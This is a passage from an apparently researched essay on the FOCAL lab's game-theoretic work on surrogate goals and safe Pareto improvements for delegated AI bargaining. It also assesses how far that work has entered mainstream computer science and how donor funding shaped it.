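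Planning in advance also requires somebody to know the possibilities and their probabilities before the game starts, as the driver does in the bar. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention two famous questions about self-locating belief where nobody has been in that position. One is whether we are living in a simulation, given that future people might run vast numbers of simulated lives. The other is whether humanity is likely to end fairly soon, since otherwise we would be surprisingly early among all the people who will ever live. An AI agent has the same difficulty in a situation its designer never considered. It has no plan to follow, so it needs some way to estimate how likely it is to be the copy that matters.

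## Instructions to bargaining agents that leave no party worse off

Designers have even less control when their agent bargains with someone else's. A failed negotiation can end in war or in one side carrying out a threat, the kind of conflict the lab's original donor hopes to prevent. But a designer who can't predict how the bargaining will go may still be able to make failure less harmful.

Oesterheld proposed a way of doing this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing suffering on a vast scale, published the first account in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and coined the term "surrogate goals". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, independently proposed something similar.

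### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adds to its original ones in the hope that threats will target it instead of what the agent originally valued. Suppose an AI agent looks after a hospital's records, and criminals threaten to delete them unless the hospital pays. The hospital could set up a worthless decoy archive and make the agent care about it exactly as much as about the real records. The agent would then pay to protect the decoy whenever it would have paid to protect the records. If criminals threaten the decoy and the agent refuses to pay, they delete files that nobody needs.

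The hospital still pays ransoms as often as before, because a surrogate goal reduces only the damage done when criminals carry out a threat. If the agent ignored threats against the decoy, criminals would go back to threatening the records.

It was less clear how to make criminals switch to the decoy without also making extortion more attractive. Baumann calls the second requirement "threatener-neutrality". Suppose a criminal would face legal risks equivalent to a $5,000 cost for deleting the real records, but only $1,000 for deleting the decoy. He will prefer the decoy, but his threat is now more believable, and people who would never have dared to threaten the records may start threatening the decoy. The hospital could compensate by making the agent care somewhat less about the decoy, but it would need to know the criminals' costs, which vary and which they have no reason to reveal.

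In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann lists such private information as one of two key obstacles. He later modelled it in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), in which only the threatener knows how much its reputation would suffer or how third parties would react. A companion paper, *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019), separately addresses uncertainty that both sides know about. The idea also needed a more general account of which conflicts it applies to and why anyone should expect the bargaining to go the same way after the change.

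### The demand game

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) model a game in which each principal sends a representative to play. By default, the principals tell their representatives to play as well as they can. The principals trust the representatives' judgement more than their own, but do not know what the representatives will do.

Their main example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, with an almost empty desert between them. Geologists have just found oil there. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without raising an army. The parliaments leave the decision to commissions led by Alice and Bob. The payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first:

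| | Bob demands, armed | Bob refrains, armed | Bob demands, unarmed | Bob refrains, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands, armed** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Alice refrains, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Alice demands, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice refrains, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An unarmed country risks invasion. Having an army and refraining from demands is better than either unarmed option whatever the other side does, so both countries will arm, which leaves the four outcomes in the top left of the table. Each commission would like to demand while the other refrains, but if both demand, they fight a devastating war. The game has several equilibria, and even brilliant strategists may not settle on the same one.

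The parliaments could agree in advance to refrain and take 1 each. But if Aliceland's parliament expects Alice to win the desert, it will not give up a payoff of 2 for a payoff of 1, and Bobbesia's parliament may feel the same about Bob. Each parliament also has a reason to claim it expects to win, even if it does not.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the parliaments jointly change the instructions:

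1. Neither commission may raise an army. Alice and Bob can only demand or refrain, unarmed.
2. If both demand, each must treat the result as if it were war, worth −5. A parliament could arrange this by paying its commission whatever it would have earned after a war.
3. All other outcomes count for the commissions as they do for the countries.

Alice and Bob now face a game with the same payoffs as the armed one, so they have the same reasons to demand or refrain. If Alice would have demanded with an army, she should now demand without one. The countries' own payoffs change in only one case:

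| What Alice and Bob choose | Countries' payoffs by default | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that every principal is certain to get at least as much as under the default instructions. The improvement is "strict" if at least one principal also has some chance of getting more.

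The parliaments do not need to know which equilibrium the commissions would have reached, or whether they would have reached one. In the equilibrium where both commissions randomise, each demands one time in six, so war breaks out one time in 36. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 5/6 to 1. If Alice and Bob are both stubborn enough to always demand, each country's payoff rises from −5 to 1. If they would always have avoided war, nothing changes.

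Each parliament has to make its instructions depend on the other's. If Bobbesia disarmed unconditionally, Aliceland could send an army and get 5. To prevent this, each parliament can use the kind of instruction found in program games, telling its commission to play the new game if the other side's instruction is analogous and otherwise to demand with an army. A country that departs from the agreement then gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can support any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, provided default play gives each principal at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

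### What the guarantee assumes

The argument assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never play a strictly dominated strategy, and removing such a strategy from the game does not change how they play. The parliaments can therefore ignore the unarmed options when they work out what would happen by default. Second, the representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if, once dominated strategies are removed, renaming the strategies and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one game into the other.

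Game theorists rarely question the first assumption, but it requires the representatives to play the game in the ordinary way. If Alice could make binding promises of her own, or if she and Bob met repeatedly, a dominated strategy might become worth playing, as cooperation does in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The second assumption is easier to doubt. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, which can depend on the names of the options. Bob might find it easier to back down before an army than before a visiting head of state, even if his payoffs are the same. In a longer version of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any such context belongs in the description of the game. If the context matters, their assumption applies only if the context can be carried over to the new game. This defends the theory by limiting where it applies. Whether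 the assumption holds for language models is an empirical question, since a model's choices may depend on whether the prompt mentions soldiers or diplomats.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show informally that representatives could satisfy both assumptions. They imagine each representative has a book with one page for every possible structure of a game without dominated strategies. To play a game, the representative removes the dominated strategies, finds the matching page and does what it recommends. Such representatives may play badly, but they play the armed and unarmed versions of the demand game the same way.

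Finding these improvements can be hard. A computer has to match every strategy that survives the removal with a strategy in the full game, so that each outcome becomes at least as good for everyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such a match exists is NP-complete, even with two players, which makes it as hard as finding a given pattern of connections inside a larger network. But the search is manageable if few strategies survive. In the demand game, four of the eight strategies survive, so there are at most 8⁴, or 4,096, ways to match them.

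The problem becomes easy if the representatives can coordinate more closely. The principals can have them choose between meaningless tokens, after deciding what each combination of tokens will lead to in the real game. For example, Alice and Bob could play the armed game on paper, with the rule that if both write "demand", both countries refrain. The principals can then replace each outcome that leaves room for improvement separately, and a computer can quickly check whether any such outcome exists. But this works only if coordinating does not change the payoffs. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The winner earns admiration for taking a real risk, and might earn none for writing "dare" on paper.

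*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), also by Oesterheld and Conitzer, returns to the logic of inferring that one game is safely better than another from knowledge of how the outcomes of different games correspond.

### When only one side changes its instructions

Aliceland and Bobbesia had to act together, but the hospital in the earlier example adopted its surrogate goal alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer also study improvements in which only one principal changes what its representative may do and how it values the results.

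In one example, two people each send a robot to work on one of two projects. The robots are more effective if they choose the same project, but their owners prefer different ones. The robots also share a resource that Robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can use it properly or try to steal it, and Robot 2 can guard it or leave access open. Stealing is always better for Robot 1's owner, so Robot 2 guards the resource, which slows down both robots.

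Robot 1's owner can forbid it to steal and tell it to value each remaining outcome as it would have valued the corresponding outcome under theft and guarding. Robot 2, which still has its ordinary instructions, now does better by leaving access open. The robots still have to settle on a project, and their incentives in that choice have not changed.

| Projects chosen by Robots 1 and 2 | Owners' payoffs by default | Owners' payoffs after the change |
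|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both owners gain in every case. But if only the first owner can commit, she could simply order her robot to work honestly on Project 2. The other robot's best reply would be to join it, which would give her 5 for certain. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other owner may refuse to give in, out of a sense of fairness or to protect his reputation. He has less reason to resist a change that leaves him better off however the robots choose.

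### Promises that others can check

Bobbesia can check that Aliceland has no army, but it may find it much harder to check what Alice is trying to achieve. An AI representative's goals would be harder still to verify. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Nathaniel Sauerberg of the University of Texas at Austin and Oesterheld address this problem by studying commitments that others can verify afterwards. Tokens help because, if both sides reveal them at the same time, everyone can see what each side promised to do for that combination and whether it did so.

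In a March 2026 seminar, the first in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* series, Sauerberg described further ways to make such improvements possible. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the token method by letting players pay each other, destroy some of their own payoff, or trade with an outsider.

Payments can help even in games that have no dominated strategies. In one version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 in a crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, Player 1 gets 6 for daring and Player 2 gets 5, while the one who swerves gets 1. The two can agree on tokens and payments that leave Player 2's payoffs unchanged and move each of Player 1's payoffs a fifth of the way towards 6:

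| Tokens chosen by Players 1 and 2 | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens and payments |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Dare, swerve | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

Player 1's payoffs have only been rescaled, so her incentives are the same as before.

More surprisingly, destroying payoffs can help. Sometimes every outcome that would be better for the first player is also better for the second, but raising the second player's payoff only in those outcomes would change his incentives. If he commits to destroying his extra gain, his payoffs stay the same and the first player can still benefit.

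The scheme with an outsider works in a version of Chicken where a player who dares alone gets 5. The players get 6 in total unless both dare and crash, which gives them −18. They agree that both will always swerve in reality and use payments to reproduce the results of their token game. If the token game ends in a crash, each must end up with −9. Since each really got 3 from swerving, they must hand over 24 in total. Before they play, they sell the right to receive this payment to an outside bettor.

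In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each dares one time in six. The right to the 24 is then worth 24/36, or about 0.67. If a bettor pays that much and the players share the money equally, their average total payoff rises from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows. The scheme reverses ordinary insurance, because the players receive a fixed sum first and pay out if they clash. The bettor profits from a clash, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld have to assume that he can't influence the players. They also assume that the players learn the sale price only after playing, since they could infer from a high price that somebody expects a clash.

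The researchers generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 strategies to find out how often such improvements exist. The table compares five kinds of commitment. Its last column gives the share of games in which the players would prefer different improvements, counting only games where both can gain.

| Kind of commitment | Games with a safe improvement | Games where only one player can gain | Players prefer different improvements |
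|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions, as in the demand game | 6.4% | 0% | 3% |
| Agreement on a single outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 0% | 35% |
| Tokens | 9.0% | 1.0% | 39% |
| Tokens and destroyed payoffs | 10.6% | 2.6% | 39% |
| Tokens and payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 63% |

The original method rarely works in random games. But real conflicts are not random, and many may resemble the demand game, in which both sides have a less destructive way to settle the dispute. Payments make improvements far more common, but in most games where payments help, only one player can benefit.

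### Agents that have beliefs about each other

Oesterheld and Conitzer designed their method for principals who can't or won't assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask whether players who do assign such probabilities, and maximise their expected payoff, would also want a safe improvement.

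In their model, each player submits a program that can renegotiate. The programs first work out what they would do by default. If the result would be wasteful, such as a crash, and the programs all accept the same alternative that is better for everyone, they switch to it. Under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player always prefers to submit a program that can renegotiate.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that each player should be willing to accept any improvement that gives it at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the version of Chicken with equal prizes for daring, that lowest payoff is 1, which a player gets by swerving while the other dares. Self-interested players can therefore turn a crash worth −9 into at least 1 for each, without first agreeing on a particular compromise.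 But the researchers also prove that renegotiation guarantees nothing above this minimum, so a player who hopes for an equal split may not get one.

### Disagreement over which improvement to adopt

The demand game has only one safe improvement of the original kind, but other games may have several that favour different players. The parties must then bargain over which one to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this problem but suggest that a player can avoid it by accepting whichever improvement the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. In many conflicts, every candidate removes the worst outcome, so even a player who accepts the other side's choice gains.

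This is good advice for someone who mainly fears war, but it lets a demanding opponent take most of the benefit. If both sides insist on their favourite, they fall back on the default instructions and lose only the chance to improve on them. The figures for random games suggest that disagreement would be rare with the original method and common with payments. In the version of Chicken with payments, Player 2 gains nothing, so he has no reason to sign. Player 1 could not safely offer him a fixed fee, because the fee would leave her worse off whenever she dares and he swerves.

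### Whether anyone would believe the commitment

An improvement works only if the parties trust each other's promises. After both commissions have demanded the desert without an army, either country might still raise one. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest contracts that refer to each other or, for software agents, programs on a blockchain that anyone can inspect. Commitments that others can check afterwards make cheating easier to detect, but someone must still be able to punish it. Companies could use a court or a deposit for this, but countries close to war may have neither.

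Better tools for commitment could also make conflict worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit to the demand before either notices that the demands are incompatible. The agenda therefore calls for work that advances cooperative commitments faster than other kinds. Safe improvements would at least limit the damage from incompatible demands if the AIs had agreed on them first.

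### Whether softer conflict leads to harder bargaining

The instructions are meant to keep Alice from taking more risks once a clash no longer means war, by making the clash as bad for her as war would have been. If her payoffs were her country's real ones, she would get 1 or 2 by demanding and 0 or 1 by refraining, so she would always demand.

Her parliament has the same temptation when it chooses whom to appoint. If it expects the agreement to hold, it gains one point by replacing Alice with a hardliner who always demands, whatever Bob does. If Bobbesia does the same, both countries still get 1, so neither is harmed in this game. But if the agreement then collapses, two hardliners with armies will go to war. The guarantee compares the new instructions with what *the same* representatives would have done by default, so it does not cover a change of representatives. To prevent this, each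 side would need a way to check that the other had chosen its representative as it would have without the agreement.

### Threateners who refuse the substitute

A criminal may keep threatening the hospital's real records because he wants future victims to fear him, and deleting a worthless archive would do little for his reputation. He may also suspect a trick and refuse on principle to reward it. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that many people seem committed to resisting manipulation. Even so, the two researchers expect a reputation for going along with one-sided safe improvements to be an advantage in most cases.

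That reply is convincing if the threatener also loses by carrying out the original threat. Bobbesia has good reason to prefer a harmless clash to a war, since war would harm it as much as Aliceland. A criminal who can delete records at little risk has much less to gain from a substitute. The hospital could make the decoy more attractive to him, for example by lowering the legal risk of deleting it, but this again raises Baumann's problem of encouraging more threats. Surrogate goals therefore seem most promising when carrying out a threat would harm both sides and each has a fairly good idea of how much it would harm the other.

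## How far the work has entered mainstream computer science

Surrogate goals took four years to get from a blog post to the proceedings of AAMAS, a large conference on multi-agent systems. AAMAS accepted about a quarter of its submissions that year, according to Conitzer's mid-2022 curriculum vitae. Acceptance by referees is only weak evidence that an idea has entered mainstream computer science, since hardly anyone may go on to use the paper. Stronger evidence would be researchers without ties to the lab or its donors building on the results, universities teaching them, people who worked on them finding ordinary jobs, and funders without longtermist aims paying for more. FOCAL easily gets its work past referees, but there is less evidence of these other signs, and it often involves the same small group of people.

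### Where the papers appear

DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists 30 conference and workshop papers by Conitzer from 2023 to 2025. ML Anthology's page on him lists one more, from the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. RankDBLP lists another, which he and Oesterheld published in 2025 at TARK, a specialised conference on rationality and knowledge. The table groups these 32 papers by topic, based on their titles. "The lab's own questions" covers papers on copies, code-reading and simulation, self-location and memory, and safe Pareto improvements, as well as the 2023 agenda.

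| Conference | All papers | The lab's own questions | Social choice and moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI (general AI) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| IJCAI (general AI) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| ICML (machine learning) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| EC (economics and computation) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| AAMAS (multi-agent systems) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| TARK (rationality and knowledge) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
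| Others | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 7 |

Eight of the ten papers on the lab's own questions appeared at AAAI, IJCAI, NeurIPS or AAMAS, where the lab's donors have no say over which papers are accepted. IJCAI published in its main track the paper by Kovařík and colleagues on paying to simulate another player, under the keyword "noncooperative games". None of the ten appeared at ICML or EC, where Conitzer published seven other papers, but he may have sent the ten elsewhere.

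The count is only a rough guide to the lab's output. It leaves out papers that members wrote without Conitzer, such as two by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, at AAMAS 2024 and AAAI 2026. It also counts one paper twice because it appeared at both AAMAS and IJCAI.

General AI conferences have mostly accepted the papers that look like game theory or complexity theory, and the work closest to the old philosophical disputes has mostly appeared elsewhere. Oesterheld and Conitzer presented their bet against causal decision theory (CDT) at a workshop on AI safety in 2020, then published it in the *Philosophical Quarterly*. Oxford University Press put it on its "Best of Philosophy" list for 2021. The theory of bounded inductive rationality appeared at TARK. DBLP lists two other papers only as preprints. One is about whether CDT can justify the best advance plan in problems like Newcomb's, and the other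 is about a device that simulates all the players together.

Fewer than a third of Conitzer's papers from these years concern the questions the lab was set up to study. Seven are about people's moral judgements or about social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The most relevant to AI safety is "Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback", a 2024 ICML position paper whose twelve authors include Tewolde and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people disagree about which answers are good. The paper argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide how to combine these ratings. Others in this group examine how people think hospitals should allocate kidneys, and whether people's moral preferences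 stay the same when researchers ask again.

Social choice is Conitzer's oldest subject. He wrote his 2006 dissertation on it and co-edited a handbook of computational social choice in 2016, so the lab's founding gifts probably had little to do with this work. Most of the remaining 15 papers are about algorithms for finding equilibria, and a few are about markets, peer review and testing AI systems.

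### Who builds on the results

Paperguide, a website that summarises research papers, lists 12 citations for the 2023 simulation paper by Kovařík and colleagues in an undated count. That is modest for a paper in IJCAI's main track, although such sites miss some citations and theoretical papers often accumulate them slowly. The count also doesn't show who cited the paper.

Several people who have developed the lab's ideas further have ties to it or its donors. Clifton, one of the three researchers who extended safe Pareto improvements to players with beliefs about each other, makes grants for the lab's original donor. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published a research agenda on the subject, has received money from the same donor and used to employ Oesterheld. *An Economy of AI Agents*, which names code-reading and imperfect memory as distinctive features of AI agents, looks more independent,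 although one of its two authors, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, edited a conference's proceedings with Conitzer in 2019 and was a prospective board member of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) in 2021.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who has discussed the bet against CDT on his blog, has no obvious connection of this kind. But one philosopher's interest is weak evidence that the work has entered mainstream computer science.

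Collaboration may be better evidence than citation, because it takes far more time, and established researchers rarely spend months on a problem they think is frivolous. Paul Goldberg, who studies the computational complexity of games at Oxford, co-wrote two of the papers on forgetful agents. The machine learning researchers Roger Grosse and Jakob Foerster co-wrote the paper on agents that see how similar they are. But personal connections must account for some of these collaborations. Conitzer also has a post at Oxford, and his doctoral supervisor, Sandholm, is another frequent co-author.

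Other people's interest in program games is even harder to credit to the lab, because Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium in 2004 and anyone who takes up the subject can start from his paper.

### Teaching, fellowships and jobs

In spring 2025, FOCAL ran a course called Foundations of Cooperative AI, which its home page describes as "a bit broader" than its research. A course introduces the material to students who did not come to the university for it. It would be a stronger sign of acceptance if professors elsewhere who had no part in the research taught the same results.

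Conitzer was teaching some of this material before the lab existed, and from the start he presented the lab's programme to both mainstream computer scientists and AI safety researchers. His curriculum vitae lists a tutorial, "Designing Agents' Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities", which he gave at AAMAS in 2019 and 2021, at AAAI and EC in 2021, and at IJCAI in 2022. Between October 2021 and July 2022 he also gave the talk "AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us" nine times. Five of those talks were to groups concerned with AI safety or cooperative AI. The others included one in the University of Toronto's distinguished lecture series and one at a conference on game theory for security.

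Tewolde's doctoral fellowship comes from CAIF, a charity that also helped to found the lab. The award shows that he is well regarded within cooperative AI, but it is little evidence of how the rest of computer science sees the subject. Sauerberg, at the University of Texas, spoke in CAIF's seminar series for its fellows. Research on safe Pareto improvements has therefore reached a second American computer science department, but partly through CAIF.

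The lab is too young to have much of a record in the job market. Kovařík and his colleagues all listed FOCAL as their affiliation on their 2023 paper. By 2025, when he published the sequel on players whose coin tosses nobody can predict with Sauerberg and others, he was at the Czech Technical University in Prague. That is an ordinary academic affiliation, though it does not show who pays his salary. Oesterheld and Tewolde have not yet finished their doctorates.

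Working on cooperation evidently did not keep two of Conitzer's earlier students from getting good jobs. Yuan Deng, his co-author on disarmament games, became a research scientist at Google, and Catherine Moon, who wrote her dissertation on cooperation, became an economist at the consulting firm Keystone Strategy. Deng, however, wrote his dissertation on a more conventional subject, the design of rules for auctions and similar settings. A harder test of mainstream acceptance will come when a member of the lab applies for a professorship mainly on the strength of work about copied or forgetful agents.

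### The 2026 call for proposals

The most substantial sign of interest from other funders came on 11 June 2026, when Google DeepMind and its partners offered up to $10 million for technical research on the safety of interacting AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the funding. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of science; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body; Google's charity, Google.org; and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). Under the terms in CAIF's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, each project can receive up to $1 million over one or two years. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce their decisions in the autumn.

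Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, cites Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 agenda in two places. The first is a list of thirteen earlier works on which recent thinking builds, beginning with Marvin Minsky in 1986. The second, more important citation is in a part about the infrastructure that agents will need in order to trust each other, such as ways to prove their identity or bind themselves to a promise. There the funders cite Conitzer and Oesterheld for a point close to the lab's founding premise. They write that AI agents differ from people because others can copy, modify, simulate, delete or inspect them, which makes familiar solutions harder to apply but also allows new ones.

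Other parts of the call resemble the lab's subjects. The funders ask for commitments that each side makes conditional on the other's, and for ways agents can commit without an outside enforcer. They suggest, for example, delegating to a program whose code the other side can check, and cite Tennenholtz. They also want protocols for renegotiating agreements that break down, and methods to detect and discourage collusion.

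The citations are weaker evidence of independent interest because CAIF was one of the funders that issued the call. CAIF helped to found the lab and has Conitzer as an adviser, so its staff would have known the agenda well. One of the three papers that the funders name as inspirations for the call is CAIF's own report, "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", whose 44 authors include Conitzer, Oesterheld and Kovařík, according to DBLP. The other two are a Google DeepMind paper about general intelligence that emerges from networks of specialised systems, and ARIA's plan for letting agents make secure contracts without intermediaries. Google DeepMind and ARIA had therefore written about interacting agents in documents of their own, and they and Schmidt Sciences jointly issued a call that uses the lab's premise.

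The funders are much less interested in the lab's usual methods. Schmidt Sciences lists "toy systems" as out of scope, and gives repeated games with a fixed table of payoffs as an example. Applicants may use such games only if they have a credible way to extend the results to large numbers of language-based agents with tools and lasting memory. The call also excludes purely conceptual or philosophical work with no plausible path to a technical implementation. A proposal to prove more theorems about two-player program games would probably be rejected as work on toy systems, and one about what Sleeping Beauty should believe would be rejected as purely philosophical. Even the lab's experiments, in which pairs of language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, would have to be extended considerably to qualify.

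The lab's funding still looks much as it did at the start, though an award to the lab would change that. The donors whom Tewolde and Conitzer thanked in 2026 are all concerned with the long-term future or the risks of advanced AI.

### What the translation gained and left out

People on internet forums had discussed many of the lab's questions for years. The lab and its collaborators wrote about them in computer science papers, which made the ideas precise enough for outsiders to check and extend. The best example is the work on forgetful agents. A forum post had already linked the best advance plan to CDT with a thirder's probabilities. The lab's researchers connected this to the economists' absentminded driver, worked out how hard such plans are to find, and tested algorithms on problems with millions of decision points. A designer needs no view on Sleeping Beauty to use an algorithm, or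 to learn from a hardness result that no fast method is likely to work in every case.

Outside referees probably improved the arguments too. Several people on LessWrong had thought of similar bets against CDT, but the published paper also answers the objections that philosophers who know the literature would raise.

Some of the forums' central topics changed in the move to mainstream computer science. One is acausal trade, in which two parties who can neither communicate nor affect each other still cooperate, because each works out what the other would do. In the lab's model of similarity, even a causal decision theorist can justify cooperating, but only because the model adds the causal link that acausal trade lacks. A principal's choice of policy affects what the other side's agent sees.

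Another is the problem of logical counterfactuals. An agent that is a fixed program may have to work out what would happen if it chose differently, even though logic already determines its choice, as it determines the result of a sum. Writers on the forums wanted an account of what "if it chose differently" means in such a case. The agents in Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory don't need one, because they learn from experience which promises of reward come true. This works for decisions that resemble earlier ones but helps little with a choice the agent will face only once.

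Updateless choice, which means following the plan one would have chosen before learning anything, fared better. The lab uses the best advance plan as its standard in problems with imperfect recall, where the designer knows all the possibilities and their probabilities. It is much less clear how to apply the idea when the agent learns a mathematical fact, because the designer would have to say how likely a false arithmetic statement was before anyone had done the calculation.

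Whether these omissions are a loss depends on what one wants from the theory. Demski and Garrabrant want to understand, in *Embedded Agency*, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself and things much like it. Someone with that aim could fairly complain that program games avoid the question, because a person outside the game chooses the program. Conitzer and Oesterheld concede much of this in their 2023 agenda.

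Conitzer has also defended the narrower approach. In 2019 he preferred restricted theories to the AI safety community's more general proposals. In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, he writes that researchers' intuitions about decisions and beliefs start to fail when they design agents unlike people, and he recommends starting with the existing literature in philosophy and game theory. This makes sense if intuitions are unreliable, since researchers can at least use a small model to find where those intuitions go wrong. But small models cover situations that a designer has foreseen, and the questions they omit matter most in unforeseen ones.

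Someone who wants a full account of rational agency could criticize the lab's models for leaving out the hardest part, while the funders of the 2026 call consider similar models too far from real AI agents. If the lab's members pursue the new funding, they will probably move further from the forums' original questions.

### What the money changed

Perhaps Conitzer would have written all these papers anyway. He has been interested in making one party's gift depend on another's since his doctoral years. In 2003 and 2004 he supervised a student at Carnegie Mellon who was building a server for negotiating donations to charity, and in 2011 he and Sandholm published a journal article on markets for charitable donations. In 2015 he published three papers on the Sleeping Beauty problem in philosophy journals. The two papers on disarmament followed in 2017 and 2018.

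The subject already had a place in mainstream computer science by May 2021, four months before the lab's largest donor made its commitment. He had won public money for the programme in 2018, when the National Science Foundation, the main American government funder of basic science, awarded him an estimated $400,000 over three years for a project called "Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence", which is also the title of his 2019 paper. In April 2021 he gave a seminar at Carnegie Mellon on "New Design Decisions for Modern AI Agents". He gave a keynote with the same title at the AAMAS conference in May, when he also received a research award from the main professional society for computing.

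But Conitzer was in contact with people worried about advanced AI before 2021. The Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, gave him about $200,000 in 2015 for a project on building ethics into AI. In January 2017 he spoke at an AI safety workshop during the Asilomar conference on beneficial AI. Oesterheld became his doctoral student in 2018, after two years at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The bet against CDT and the first paper on safe Pareto improvements both came after Oesterheld arrived, and he had proposed the idea behind that paper in 2016. So the community around the donors was already influencing Conitzer's research, more through people than money.

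The gifts allowed the work to grow. Conitzer expected them to last three to five years, which comes to between $700,000 and about $1.2 million a year, compared with about $133,000 a year from the National Science Foundation's grant. Judging by titles, he published about six papers on the lab's own questions from 2015 to 2021, or slightly under one a year, and ten from 2023 to 2025, or more than three a year.

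The clearest change was in who did the research. Conitzer wrote the three Sleeping Beauty papers alone. The subjects his curriculum vitae lists for his postdoctoral researchers up to 2022 include auctions, voting, moral AI and machine learning with strategic data, but not decision theory or self-locating belief. Oesterheld was the only one of his doctoral students up to then whom he described as working on decision theory. A professor can write an occasional philosophical paper without a grant, but needs funding to have several people work on the subject for years.

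Oesterheld co-wrote eight of the ten papers from 2023 to 2025, and he would have been at Carnegie Mellon even without the gifts. Six of the ten were also co-written by Cooper, Kovařík or Tewolde, who all joined after the gifts arrived. Without the lab, Conitzer and Oesterheld would probably have kept writing about bets and bargaining, but there would have been much less work on forgetful agents and on what it takes to simulate an opponent.
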